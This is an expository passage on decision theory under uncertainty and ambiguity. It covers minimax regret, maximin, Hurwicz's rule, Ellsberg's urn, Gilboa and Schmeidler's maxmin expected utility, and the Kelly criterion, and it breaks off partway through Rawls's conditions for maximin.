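The dependence on the menu is easier to accept when a group is choosing. Savage imagined people who share utilities but have different probabilities and must choose one act together. Each person's regret is the expected utility of their favourite act minus that of the chosen act, and the group chooses the act that makes the largest regret as small as possible. A banquet committee that has nearly agreed on chicken might compromise on duck after learning that goose is available. Somebody's favourite has changed, so a fair compromise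 may change too. Savage admitted that the rule is undemocratic, because an opinion has the same influence whether one member holds it or fifty do.

Gulko and Leung (2018) point out in *Maximin Safety* that adding an act to the menu doesn't change the other acts' regrets if another available act beats it in every state, because the added act can't raise the best payoff in any state. But adding a worse option can change people's choices. In an experiment the paper cites, 36% of 106 people chose a good pen over $6 in cash, while 46% of another 115 people chose the good pen when an ugly pen was also offered. Gulko and Leung propose a rule that can produce such shifts. It compares each act's payoff with the worst available payoff in each state, and picks the act whose smallest margin is largest.

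They defend this rule with a story about hunters running from a bear, each of whom needs only to outrun the slowest. But the payoffs in their table are distances, and a hunter cares about distance only because it affects whether the bear catches him. If we take account of how fast the others run when we measure his utility, he doesn't need a new rule.

### Guarantees that rely on a coin

So far the agent has had to choose a single act. Suppose its two acts are (0, 10) and (10, 0), and it can also choose between them by tossing a fair coin. Each act alone guarantees only 0, but with the coin toss the agent's expected payoff is 5 in each state.

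An expected-utility maximiser could also arrive at 5. If it assigns state 2 probability q, its best act has an expected utility equal to the larger of 10q and 10(1 − q). This is lowest when q is 1/2, where it equals 5, so we call 1/2 the least favourable probability.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two numbers always match if there are finitely many acts and states:

the highest expected payoff that a mixture can guarantee in every state = the best expected utility under the least favourable probability.

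The easy half of this minimax theorem is that no probability can bring the best expected utility below the best guarantee. If a mixture has an expected payoff of at least 5 in every state, it has an expected utility of at least 5 under any probability, and some act in the mixture must do at least as well. The harder half is that some probability brings the best expected utility down to the best guarantee. The maximin mixture is therefore also one of the best choices for an expected-utility maximiser that holds this least favourable probability.

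That probability depends on the payoffs, not on evidence about the states, which can have strange results. Suppose the second act pays (2, 0) instead of (10, 0). The least favourable probability of state 2 falls from 1/2 to 1/6, at which both acts have an expected utility of about 1.67. To guarantee this expected utility in each state, the agent must take the second act five times out of six. When the act paid 10, the agent took it only half the time, so lowering its payoff makes the agent choose it more often.

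This would make sense against an opponent. Von Neumann's theorem was about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and an opponent who knew that we usually took the first act would choose state 1. But whether a ladder is sound doesn't depend on what would hurt us most. Savage thought that people who objected that his rule treated nature as an enemy had confused regret with negative payoffs. Yet minimax regret also has odd results when the agent can toss a coin. Savage imagined someone being offered an even-money bet that cars with internal combustion engines would be obsolete by 1970. Refusing and accepting have equal and opposite regrets, so under the rule the person should toss a coin, although almost everyone in 1954 would have refused.

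Adding D also has a different effect when the agent can mix acts. Without D, the agent can reduce its largest expected regret to 1.6 by taking C with a probability of 80% and B otherwise. With D, it does best by taking C about 74% of the time and D the rest. Adding D still changes how the agent treats the original acts, since it no longer uses B, but the agent now sometimes takes D, which it never did without mixtures.

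The mixture guarantees only an average payoff of 5. Once the coin has landed, the agent holds either (0, 10) or (10, 0) and may end up with nothing. An average is also meaningful only if the payoffs are cardinal. If a sure 4 is available too, the agent again has to choose between 4 for certain and an even chance of 10 or nothing. It should prefer the mixture if the payoffs are utilities, but the sure 4 if its utility is the square root of the payoff. Maximin without mixtures uses only the order of the payoffs, so it takes the sure 4 in both cases.

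An agent that uses mixtures may also find it hard to stop tossing the coin. After the toss has selected an act, the guarantee is 0, and the agent could raise it to 5 by tossing again. To stop, it has to stick to the first result, much as McClennen's resolute chooser sticks to her plan. An expected-utility maximiser never has this problem, because a mixture's expected utility is an average of its acts' expected utilities and so can't be higher than all of them.

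Statisticians nevertheless use mixtures whenever they take a random sample, and Savage gave an example of why this helps. Three numbered coins are either two pennies and a dime or two dimes and a penny, in an unknown order. A man must say whether the odd coin is a penny or a dime, and he pays 8 if he is wrong. He may first look at one coin for a fee of 1.

If he doesn't look, the best he can do is toss a coin of his own, at an expected cost of 4. If he always looks at coin 1, the coins may be arranged so that this doesn't help, and he can only limit his expected cost to 5. But if he picks one of the three at random and names the other denomination, he is wrong only if he picked the odd coin. His expected cost is then 1 + 8/3, or about 3.67, however the coins are arranged.

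In Savage's full version, the man also pays a tax of 10 if the odd coin is a penny and receives a bonus of 20 if it is a dime. He can't affect either, so they leave his regrets unchanged. But if he applies maximin to his total payoff, the tax leads him to say "penny" every time and never look. His worst possible total is then −10, and any other policy risks something lower.

### Which axioms lead to which rule

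Hurwicz and others looked for axioms that would support a rule for agents without probabilities, as Savage's postulates support expected utility. Hurwicz published a first result in 1951 and an improved one with Kenneth Arrow. Arrow and Hurwicz (1972), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, tried to characterise complete ignorance about the state. Their theorem uses roughly four conditions:

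1. The agent ranks acts consistently, whatever else is on the menu.
2. An act that does at least as well as another in every state is at least as good.
3. It doesn't matter how we label the states.
4. If every act gives the same payoff in one state as in another, we can merge the two states without changing the ranking.

The fourth condition expresses ignorance most directly. An ignorant agent has no reason to treat an event as more likely because it contains more states, though an agent who assigns probabilities usually would. Together, the four conditions imply that only an act's best and worst payoffs matter.

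To see why, compare (0, 0, 10) with (10, 10, 0). Each act pays the same in the first two states, so we can merge those states, which leaves (0, 10) and (10, 0). These tie because they differ only in how the states are labelled, so the original acts tie too. Relabelling the states turns (10, 10, 0) into (0, 10, 10), so (0, 0, 10) is exactly as good as (0, 10, 10). Any act (0, x, 10) with x between 0 and 10 must then be as good as both, by the second condition.

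It follows that (0, 1, 10) and (0, 9, 10) tie, although the second is better in one state and worse in none. If we require the agent to prefer the second, the conditions contradict each other, as the philosopher Johan Gustafsson also noticed. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) attributes the contradiction to the fourth condition. It proposes weighting every payoff by its rank from worst to best, as Buchak's formula does when all the states are equally likely.

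But the axioms it offers for this rule are too strong. They require two equally good acts to remain equally good when the same act is added to each. Since (1, 0) and (0, 1) tie, adding (0, 1) to each gives two acts that must also tie, (1, 1) and (0, 2). They tie only if the best and worst payoffs have equal weight.

John Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) uses axioms to compare several rules, including maximin, Hurwicz's rule and the rule of treating all states as equally probable. Maskin's *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (1979) restates the results for those three. The conditions that separate the rules are below, with minimax regret added for comparison.

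| Condition | Equal probabilities | Maximin | Hurwicz (α above 0) | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rest of the menu doesn't affect how two acts compare | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Merging duplicate states changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adding a constant to every act's payoff in one state changes nothing | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| If two acts are both best, so is an available act that averages their payoffs | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

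Milnor also required that the labels of the states not matter and that an act be better if it is better in every state. Given these requirements, the first and third conditions lead to the rule that assigns every state equal probability. The first, second and fourth lead to maximin, if we also rule out sudden jumps in preference. If we replace the fourth condition with the requirement that changing the zero and unit of utility makes no difference, we get Hurwicz's rule, which includes maximin as a special case.

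The averaging condition excludes every α above 0. The acts (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 0) are equally good, and their average is (0, 5, 5). Averaging leaves the worst payoff at 0 but lowers the best from 10 to 5, so an agent that gives any weight to the best payoff likes the average less.

Milnor's results also show that we can't repair minimax regret by making it ignore the menu. If we keep the third condition, which lets the man with the three coins ignore his tax, we get equal probabilities. But equal probabilities make the choice depend on how we divide the states. In the opening table, C averages 5.5 and B averages 5. If we split state 2 into "rain in the morning" and "rain in the afternoon", B averages 6.67 and C only 6.33. An agent without probabilities has to accept one of these three kinds of arbitrariness, and it isn't obvious that dependence on the menu is the worst.

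Maskin thought it odd to start from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which are about probabilities, in a theory for agents that reject them. He derived maximin without those axioms, using only the order of the consequences. He also derived a refinement called lexicographic maximin, which compares the worst payoffs first, then the second worst if those tie, and so on. It ranks (5, 0) above (1, 0), and it satisfies P2 when there are finitely many states. One of Maskin's conditions for it is that states in which all the acts are equally good should not affect the choice, which closely resembles P2.

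Under the refinement, merging duplicate states can change which act ranks higher. The refinement ranks (0, 2) above (1, 0), because the worst payoffs tie and 2 is more than 1. If we split the first state in two, the acts become (0, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 0), and the second ranks higher. When the worst payoffs differ, the refinement is as cautious as maximin, so it would still have us throw away the ladder despite a nearly perfect test.

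A common complaint about maximin is that a single terrible state can determine the choice. Puppe and Schlag (2006) found that when different states allow different payoffs, Milnor's axioms still lead to maximin if the ranges of possible payoffs overlap from state to state. But if every payoff in some states is lower than every payoff in the others, the agent may ignore the bad states without violating the axioms. Suppose that a severe earthquake would leave a firm worse off than anything that could happen without one, whatever the firm does. The firm could then plan as if there would be no earthquake, even if some plans would reduce the damage.

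## Should the worst case decide when probabilities are unknown?

The rules of Wald, Savage and Hurwicz are for agents who have no probabilities. More often, an agent knows some probabilities but not others, like the man who knew how accurate the test was but not how likely the ladder was to be sound. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that in some decisions of this kind, many reasonable people don't follow Savage's postulates and don't want to.

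### Thirty red balls and sixty unknown ones

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. We draw one ball and offer these bets.

| Bet | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow". Each time they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know, 1/3 in the first pair and 2/3 in the second. But the two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow, so under P2, anyone who prefers red to black must also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow".

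No probabilities fit these choices, because the first requires black to be less likely than red and the second requires it to be more likely. Changing the utilities doesn't help, since there are only two possible payoffs. Buchak's formula can explain Allais's choices but not these, because when two bets offer the same single prize, her agent never prefers the one less likely to win.

The rules for choosing without probabilities don't predict the usual choices either. Every bet could pay $100 or nothing, so maximin and Hurwicz's rule rank all four equally. Minimax regret produces a tie within each pair, and so does treating the three colours as equally likely. Ellsberg observed that none of the familiar criteria matched the usual choices, although people made them deliberately and consistently.

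Economists call this pattern ambiguity aversion. Ambiguity is uncertainty in which the agent has no single probability for the relevant events, and an ambiguity-averse agent prefers to bet on known chances. A version with two urns makes it less plausible that people avoid black only because they think someone has rigged the urn against them. Urn A holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and urn B holds 100 balls, red and black in unknown proportions. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, report that people don't care which colour they bet on in either urn, but prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B. If they had probabilities for urn B, red and black would each have to be less than 50% likely, which is impossible because the two must add up to 100%.

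Such choices are common but far from universal. *How Much Ambiguity Aversion*, by Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, reports that most subjects in earlier experiments avoided ambiguity when they could win money, while the results for losses were mixed. In their own experiment, the three looked for the chance of drawing a red ball at which people became indifferent between the bets with known and unknown odds. The rule that treats the unknown colours as equally likely predicted people's answers better than the rival rules did, and ambiguity aversion was only a secondary effect.

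Some people avoid ambiguity because they lack evidence for the probabilities, not because they are suspicious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three tennis matches. A woman knows that the players in the first match are evenly matched. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she knows that one player is much better, but not which. Her information favours neither player in any of the matches, so she might call each match fifty-fifty. But it seems reasonable for her to bet only on the first, where she has evidence for that probability.

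### The lowest expected utility in a set

Gilboa and Schmeidler's solution is to give the agent a set of probabilities instead of one. The agent works out an act's expected utility under every probability in the set, takes the lowest result as the value of the act, and chooses the act with the highest value. In the urn, the probability of red is 1/3 and the probability of black can be anything from 0 to 2/3. If winning has a utility of 1 and losing has a utility of 0, the bets have these expected utilities:

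| Bet | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The agent prefers red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", as most people do.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms about acts whose consequences can be lotteries with known chances. This allows two acts to be mixed, for instance with a fair coin. Under the usual independence axiom, mixing acts f and g with the same third act h never changes which one the agent prefers.

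The urn shows why an ambiguity-averse agent would object. Let f be the bet on red, g the bet on black and h the bet on yellow. Tossing a coin to choose between the bets on red and yellow gives a 1/6 chance of winning if the urn has no yellow balls, and 1/2 if it has sixty. Tossing a coin to choose between black and yellow gives a 1/3 chance, whatever the urn contains. The agent can therefore prefer red to black and still prefer the second coin toss to the first, because the bet on yellow hedges the uncertainty about black.

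Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened the axiom to certainty-independence, which covers only cases in which h gives the same lottery in every state, since such an act can't hedge anything. They then added uncertainty aversion, which requires an agent who is indifferent between f and g to like any mixture of them at least as much as f. Under their other, more familiar axioms, the agent can rank all acts consistently, has continuous preferences, likes an act at least as much as another that is no better in any state, and isn't indifferent among all acts.

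In the theorem that Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989, these axioms hold exactly when there are a utility u and a set C of probabilities such that

f ≽ g if and only if the lowest EU(f) over C ≥ the lowest EU(g) over C.

The utility is fixed except for its zero and unit, and C is unique if it is closed and contains every average of its members. The agent maximises expected utility if C has only one member, and follows maximin if C contains every probability. Gilboa and Schmeidler pointed out that C could also be the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem, in which case their axioms lead to Wald's rule.

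### A guarantee of expected utility

An agent that bets on "black or yellow" has secured an expected utility of 2/3, but it will win nothing a third of the time. The rule guarantees only an average utility, and only if the set of probabilities contains the correct one.

The rule averages utilities, so they must be measured properly. Suppose an agent can either achieve four goals for certain or toss a coin that gives ten goals on heads and none on tails, and knows only that the chance of heads is between 0.45 and 0.6. If its utility is the number of goals, the toss has a lowest expected utility of 4.5, compared with 4 for the certain option, so the agent should toss the coin. If its utility is the square root of that number, the toss has a lowest expected utility of about 1.42, compared with 2 for the certain option, so the agent should take the four goals. We can measure its utility with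 standard gambles as long as they use known chances, because without ambiguity this agent satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

The rule makes an agent cautious only about probabilities the agent doesn't know. Suppose an agent has no idea which of two states it is in. Plan A gives a 1% chance of 500 in either state and otherwise nothing. Plan B gives 4 for certain in the first state and 10 for certain in the second. Plan A has an expected utility of 5 in both states, while plan B's lowest is 4, so the agent chooses plan A, even though plan A has a 99% chance of yielding nothing and plan B guarantees at least 4.

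If the numbers are utilities, a 1% chance of 500 is as good as a certain 5, so the risk of getting nothing is no objection to plan A. Someone who finds plan A reckless may be thinking of the numbers as dollars. The objection to choosing plan A is that it ignores how much better plan B is in the second state. An expected-utility maximiser would choose plan B unless it was at least five-sixths sure of being in the first state.

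### Choosing the set

The contents of the urn suggest an obvious set of probabilities, but most decisions have no obvious set. If the agent includes too many probabilities, it becomes extremely cautious. In the third tennis match, the woman might decide that the first player's chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 1. The lowest expected utility of a bet on either player is then the utility of losing her stake, so she would refuse to risk a dollar to win a billion. Yet if she picked a player by tossing a coin, she would have an even chance of winning the billion.

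An agent with too large a set may also be unable to learn. Suppose the set contains every possible opinion about the bias of a coin. Some of these favour tails so strongly that they make another head very unlikely even after a thousand heads in a row. If the agent updates each opinion separately, the chance of heads on the next toss still ranges from almost 0 to 1. To learn anything, the agent has to exclude the opinions that change least in response to evidence, and the evidence doesn't determine exactly which ones to exclude.

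One solution, which Ellsberg proposed, is to combine the lowest expected utility with a best estimate. With a confidence of ρ in the estimate, an act is worth

ρ × (expected utility on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected utility).

Suppose the agent's best estimate is that the three colours are equally likely, and its confidence is 3/4. Black is then worth 1/4 and "red or yellow" is worth 7/12, so the agent still makes the usual choices but needs less compensation to change them. Taking the lowest expected utility over a smaller set of probabilities, with black between 1/4 and 5/12, gives the same values. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin instead included only the probabilities the agent considers reliable enough.

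All of these proposals require a judgment about how much to trust the evidence. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem can't supply that judgment, because it derives the set of probabilities from the agent's preferences. An agent with a small set may have good evidence, or it may not mind ambiguity much.

### Unranked bets and averaged probabilities

Truman Bewley proposed a different use for the set in 1986. His agent prefers one act to another only if the first has the higher expected utility under every probability in the set. If different probabilities favor different acts, the agent can't rank them and stays with what it already has. It can't rank red against black, because black is the better bet if the urn has more than thirty black balls and the worse bet if it has fewer. For the same reason, it can't rank "red or yellow" against "black or yellow". The theory keeps the idea behind P2 but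 drops P1's requirement that an agent can compare every pair of acts, which Savage himself was tentative about. It permits Ellsberg's choices but doesn't explain why people make them.

Leaving acts unranked can be more reasonable than ranking them by their lowest expected utility. Suppose the agent can bet on black, bet on yellow, or take a certain utility of 0.3. The probabilities of black and yellow add up to 2/3, so under every probability in the set at least one of the bets is worth 1/3 or more, and the certain 0.3 is never the best option. But each bet has a lowest expected utility of 0, so Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent takes the 0.3. Isaac Levi's rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia calls E-admissibility, forbids this because it allows an act only if that act is best under some probability in the set. Bewley's agent may take the 0.3, because neither bet beats it under every probability.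 The agent doesn't know which bet is better, but tossing a coin to choose between them would be worth 1/3.

In 2005, Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published a "smooth" model that takes account of the whole set, not just its worst member. The agent assigns a probability to each possible composition of the urn, calculates an act's expected utility under each, applies a second function φ to these expected utilities, and averages the results. If φ is concave, the agent dislikes acts whose expected utility depends heavily on the composition. For example, suppose the sixty balls are equally likely to be all black or all yellow, and φ is the square root.

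| Bet | If all sixty are black | If all sixty are yellow | Average after taking square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.58 |
| Black | 2/3 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.82 |

This agent also makes the usual choices. As φ becomes more sharply curved, the smooth model approaches Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, and if φ is a straight line, the model reduces to expected utility. The agent can accept a slightly lower payoff in the worst case for a large gain in other cases. But the agent needs a probability for each composition of the urn, and someone who has those could use them to calculate a single probability for each outcome of the draw and maximise expected utility. To justify the smooth model, we need a reason to treat uncertainty about the composition differently from uncertainty about the draw.

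### Paying not to learn

Suppose an agent that uses Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule must choose between bets on "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". It values the first at 1/3 and the second at 2/3, so it prefers the second. Before it chooses, we offer to draw the ball and announce whether it is yellow. If the ball is yellow, the agent wins with either bet. Otherwise, the agent must choose between red and black.

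At the start, the agent prefers to choose black, since this plan amounts to betting on "black or yellow". Suppose we then announce that the ball isn't yellow, and the agent updates every probability in its set. If the urn has sixty black balls, the chance of red is still 1/3. If it has none, the ball must be red. The lowest expected utility is therefore 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent switches to red and ends up with "red or yellow", the bet it liked less at the start.

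If the agent foresees the switch, it will refuse to hear the announcement, and would give up as much as a third of the prize's utility to avoid hearing it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that most economists would consider this absurd. They argue the same about other behaviour that follows from accepting Ellsberg's choices as rational, such as letting irrelevant sunk costs affect a decision. They conclude that people who feel drawn to Ellsberg's choices should reconsider them.

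Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the agent does not object to information itself. If the agent could commit at the start to choosing black, it would value the versions with and without the announcement equally, at 2/3. It refuses the announcement because, without that commitment, hearing the announcement would lead the agent to make a choice it now wants to prevent. An agent that values both information and commitment may have to give up one to keep the other.

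Siniscalchi's title refers to a more general trade-off. We might want an agent to judge each later decision only by what can still happen, and also to carry out the plans it made at the start. Together, these requirements are equivalent to P2 combined with Savage's rule for updating preferences. Allowing every attitude to ambiguity therefore means relaxing at least one of the two requirements.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider keep both requirements for a given sequence of announcements, but restrict which sets of probabilities the agent may have. This restriction has a serious drawback in Ellsberg's urn. To prevent the agent from reversing its plan after our announcement, we have to add to its set every combination of a probability that the ball is yellow with a probability that a non-yellow ball is red. The chance of red then ranges from 1/9 to 1, although we know that exactly thirty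 of the ninety balls are red. The lowest expected utility is now 0 for "black or yellow" and still 1/3 for "red or yellow", so the agent no longer makes the second of Ellsberg's choices.

Eran Hanany and Klibanoff instead let the agent's original plan influence how it updates its beliefs. After hearing that the ball isn't yellow, the agent might keep only the probability distribution that made all three colours equally likely. Red and black are then equally likely, so the agent has no reason to abandon black. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that this distorts the agent's beliefs to fit its plans. Siniscalchi shares some of their misgivings, but answers that letting earlier plans matter is the whole purpose of the approach.

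He also argues that if an agent has thought through these consequences and isn't ashamed of them, critics who still object are only expressing their own preferences. That seems too generous, because an agent that refuses a useful announcement can lose something it wants, whether or not it feels ashamed. But this loss occurs only when the agent can't commit itself, as with the woman who held Allais's gambles, so it isn't a reason to reject Ellsberg's choices in a single decision.

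### Does the rule treat nature as an enemy?

When the agent evaluates the bet on black, it supposes that the urn has no black balls, but when it evaluates "red or yellow", it supposes that the urn has sixty black balls. No single belief about the urn could support both calculations. The agent chooses as if an opponent filled the urn after hearing its bet. This makes sense against a real opponent, but not when someone with no interest in the result filled the urn beforehand.

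A defender can say that the agent doesn't believe in any such opponent. It wants an assurance that holds whatever the urn contains, and it gets one by checking the worst composition for each bet. This describes the rule fairly, but it doesn't show that the assurance is worth what the agent gives up for it. An agent that takes a certain 0.3 over the bets on black and yellow gives up value for protection that it could have had without this loss. Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1961 that tossing a coin to choose between black and yellow gives a 1/3 chance of winning whatever the urn contains. The axiom of uncertainty aversion requires the agent to like this mixture at least as much as either bet. But the agent then has to stick to the result of the toss, as it does under maximin.

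Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, tests decision rules by asking whether they would recommend themselves. A pair of choices that he uses against maximin shows how a rule can fail. In one, the agent can have 1 for certain or 3 if it rains. In the other, it can have 1 for certain or 3 if it stays dry. Suppose the agent will face one of these choices, each with a probability of one half, and considers every probability of rain possible. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule takes the certain 1 in both cases. But if p is the probability of rain, a policy of always gambling has an expected utility of

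1/2 × 3p + 1/2 × 3(1 − p) = 1.5,

whatever p is. Judged by its lowest expected utility, gambling is the better policy. An agent that treated rain as 50% likely and maximised expected utility would follow it.

Pettigrew finds the same result when the agent expects a choice between two acts in two states, with all the payoffs drawn evenly from 0 to 1. If the probability of the first state can be anything from 0 up to some limit, then by its own rule the agent should use the midpoint of the range and maximise expected utility. Savage's rule passes the test. Maximin also passes, but only because every rule has a worst-case payoff of 0.

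He considers this a stronger objection than sequences of choices in which a rule does badly, because gains elsewhere might offset those losses. The objection is a good argument against using the lowest expected utility as an everyday policy, since bets that depend on rain and bets that depend on dry weather hedge each other. It is less persuasive for an agent that already knows which decision it faces and doesn't expect other decisions to offset it.

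### Is one probability always better than a set?

In a special issue of Economics and Philosophy (2009) on ambiguity aversion, Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and Schmeidler questioned whether it is always rational to satisfy Savage's axioms. They argued that an agent without relevant information can only choose a probability arbitrarily, and that admitting this may be more rational than pretending to know. In their view, a rational agent should have consistent preferences and be able to justify its beliefs, but sometimes has to compromise between the two.

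They also thought Savage's axioms are more convincing when the problem itself supplies the states. If we have to construct the states ourselves, by listing everything that each act might lead to, the agent must rank a huge number of imaginary acts. Its answers may be too artificial to reveal its beliefs.

In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, published in the same issue, Nehring (2009) agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that theories of ambiguity aversion haven't shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational. But he thinks the agent should look for a robust choice rather than go back to a single probability. He also thinks that which choice is robust depends on the other options available. An agent may therefore be reasonable in violating the usual requirements of consistency between menus, much as Savage allowed for minimax regret.

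Ellsberg's urn is not the best case for Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, because we know nothing that favours black over yellow, and that gives at least some justification for assigning each a probability of 1/3. Someone estimating the chance of a war in the next ten years has no such symmetry, and a precise answer of 7% would be hard to defend. But a range from 3% to 15% also has precise limits, and an agent that judges each option by its lowest expected utility may choose differently if the upper limit is 14%. With a set of probabilities, the agent doesn't have to claim that 7% is right and 8% is wrong, but it still has to decide which probabilities are too extreme to include.

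## When should a guarantee be preferred to a higher expected value?

An agent may take a guarantee because its own utilities favour it, or because it is willing to give up some expected utility to be safe. The standard gamble lets us tell these cases apart. Suppose the agent can have an outcome m for certain or a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The guarantee has the higher expected utility exactly when

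[u(m) − u(worst)] / [u(best) − u(worst)] > p.

The left-hand side is the agent's utility for m on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. If the gamble has other possible outcomes, we replace p with the gamble's expected utility on the same scale.

An agent might have to choose between achieving four goals for certain and tossing a fair coin for all ten or none. If the utility of four goals is 0.7 of the way from the utility of none to the utility of ten, the agent maximises expected utility by taking the four. If it is only 0.4 of the way, the coin toss has the higher expected utility, and the agent needs some other reason to prefer the guarantee. People usually give one of six reasons, and most of them affect either this fraction or p, the probability of winning the gamble.

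| Reason for taking the guarantee | Does expected utility agree? |
|---|---|
| An opponent chooses the state after seeing the policy | Yes, if an opponent is likely enough |
| All is lost below some threshold | Yes, if the guarantee clears the threshold |
| Repeated stakes can ruin the agent | Yes, unless utility is close to linear in wealth |
| The probabilities are unknown | Yes, if the guarantee is nearly as good as the best outcome; otherwise it depends on the missing probabilities |
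| The agent distrusts its own model | Sometimes, depending on what happens if the model is wrong |
| The guarantee costs little | Yes, if it removes a large enough risk |

### An opponent or a threshold

Maximin, expected utility and minimax regret disagreed earlier over three acts. A always yields a utility of 4, B yields 0 in state 1 and 10 in state 2, and C yields 3 and 8. State 2 normally has a probability of 0.8, but with probability q, an opponent will see which act the agent has chosen and pick the worse state for it. The expected utilities are 4 for A, 8 − 8q for B and 7 − 4q for C. The agent should choose B if q is below 1/4, C if q is between 1/4 and 3/4, and A, the maximin choice, only if q is above 3/4.

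Maximizing expected utility therefore means choosing the full guarantee when an opponent is likely enough. In Savage's framework, states don't depend on the act, so we have to count the opponent's response as part of the consequence. If the opponent can see the agent's policy but not the result of the agent's coin toss, choosing randomly between acts may guarantee a higher average payoff, as in von Neumann's minimax theorem.

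A threshold instead affects the utility of the guaranteed payoff. If a family needs four sacks of grain to survive the winter and has little use for more, the utility of four sacks might be 95% of the way from that of none to that of ten. The family should then choose a guaranteed four sacks over any gamble between none and ten unless the chance of ten is above 95%. If it needs five sacks, four won't be enough, so it should gamble, like the agent whose task needed eight processors.

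Some people want to give catastrophes more weight than this. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* discusses the philosopher Martin Peterson's definition of a catastrophe as any outcome whose utility is below some threshold. An expected-utility maximiser gives such outcomes no extra weight, since their utilities already reflect how bad they are. Peterson proved that being averse to catastrophes in this sense violates principles even weaker than those of expected utility.

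Expected utility theory also implies that a small enough risk of human extinction is worth taking for a 0.1% rise in world output, which may seem wrong. Stefánsson answers, much as Savage did, that we risk death for modest gains whenever we cross a road. Extinction is far worse than one death, so the acceptable risk must be far smaller, but it can still be above zero.

### Winning 60% of the time and going broke

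Suppose an agent can make a series of independent even-money bets, each with a 60% chance of winning. Every dollar it stakes returns $1.20 on average. If it stakes all its wealth on each of ten bets, its expected wealth grows by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. But it has only a 0.6¹⁰ chance, or about 0.6%, of winning all ten and ending with 1,024 times its original wealth, and a single loss leaves it with nothing.

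Whether the agent should keep its money instead of betting depends on how its utility varies with wealth. If utility is linear in wealth, the utility of its present wealth is 1/1,024, or about 0.1%, of the way from the utility of having nothing to that of the best outcome. This is less than the bet's 0.6% chance of the best outcome, so the agent should bet. If utility is the square root of wealth, the fraction is 1/32, or about 3%, so the agent should keep its money.

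The agent can do better than either by staking part of its wealth each time. In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out how to make a gambler's wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. For these bets, the gambler should stake the fraction f that maximises

0.6 × log(1 + f) + 0.4 × log(1 − f).

The answer is 20%, the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. Here are the results of staking the same fraction in each of a hundred rounds, as multiples of the original wealth.

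| Fraction staked | Expected wealth | Median wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 50.5 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 2,200 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 83 million | 0 |

An agent that stakes 40% of its wealth on each bet has an expected final wealth of 2,200 times its starting wealth, but it loses money more often than not. A few extremely lucky sequences of bets account for most of the average.

Kelly's gambler maximises expected utility, where utility is the logarithm of wealth, as Bernoulli proposed. Losing everything is infinitely bad for this gambler, so no prize could justify staking it all. Given enough rounds, the gambler will almost certainly end up richer than anyone who always stakes a different fraction of their wealth.

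Samuelson objected that this doesn't make Kelly's fraction the best one for everybody, because not everyone's utility is measured by growth. An agent whose utility is the square root of its wealth should stake about 38%. Over a hundred rounds, Kelly's 20% would leave it richer about 82% of the time, but it still prefers 38% because the gains it would miss in the remaining cases are so large. It considers a hundred bets at 38% as good as multiplying its wealth by 50 for certain, and a hundred at 20% only as good as multiplying it by 20. A more cautious agent, whose utility is −1 divided by its wealth, should stake about 10%. These fractions stay the same however many rounds are played.

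Samuelson is right about this, but all three agents keep most of their wealth out of each bet. An agent should stake everything only if its utility is close to linear up to a thousand times its present wealth. Hardly anyone values money like that. Near-linear utility is more plausible for someone who gives all their winnings to a very large cause, where the last dollar does about as much good as the first.

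### The dull job and the plane crash

When the probabilities are unknown, we can calculate the fraction but have no probability to compare it with. The best-known argument for maximin in such cases comes from political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) imagines people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. He argues that they would secure equal basic liberties first, and then allow inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. He notes that a person would choose the same principles if an enemy were going to assign him his place.

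Rawls doesn't suppose that there is any such enemy, and he says that maximin is generally a poor guide to choice under uncertainty. Borrowing from the economist William Fellner, he lists three conditions that make it plausible:

1. The person choosing doesn't know the probabilities, or has good reason to distrust any estimate of them.
2. The person cares very little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin secures.
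3. The other options could lead to outcomes that the person could hardly accept.

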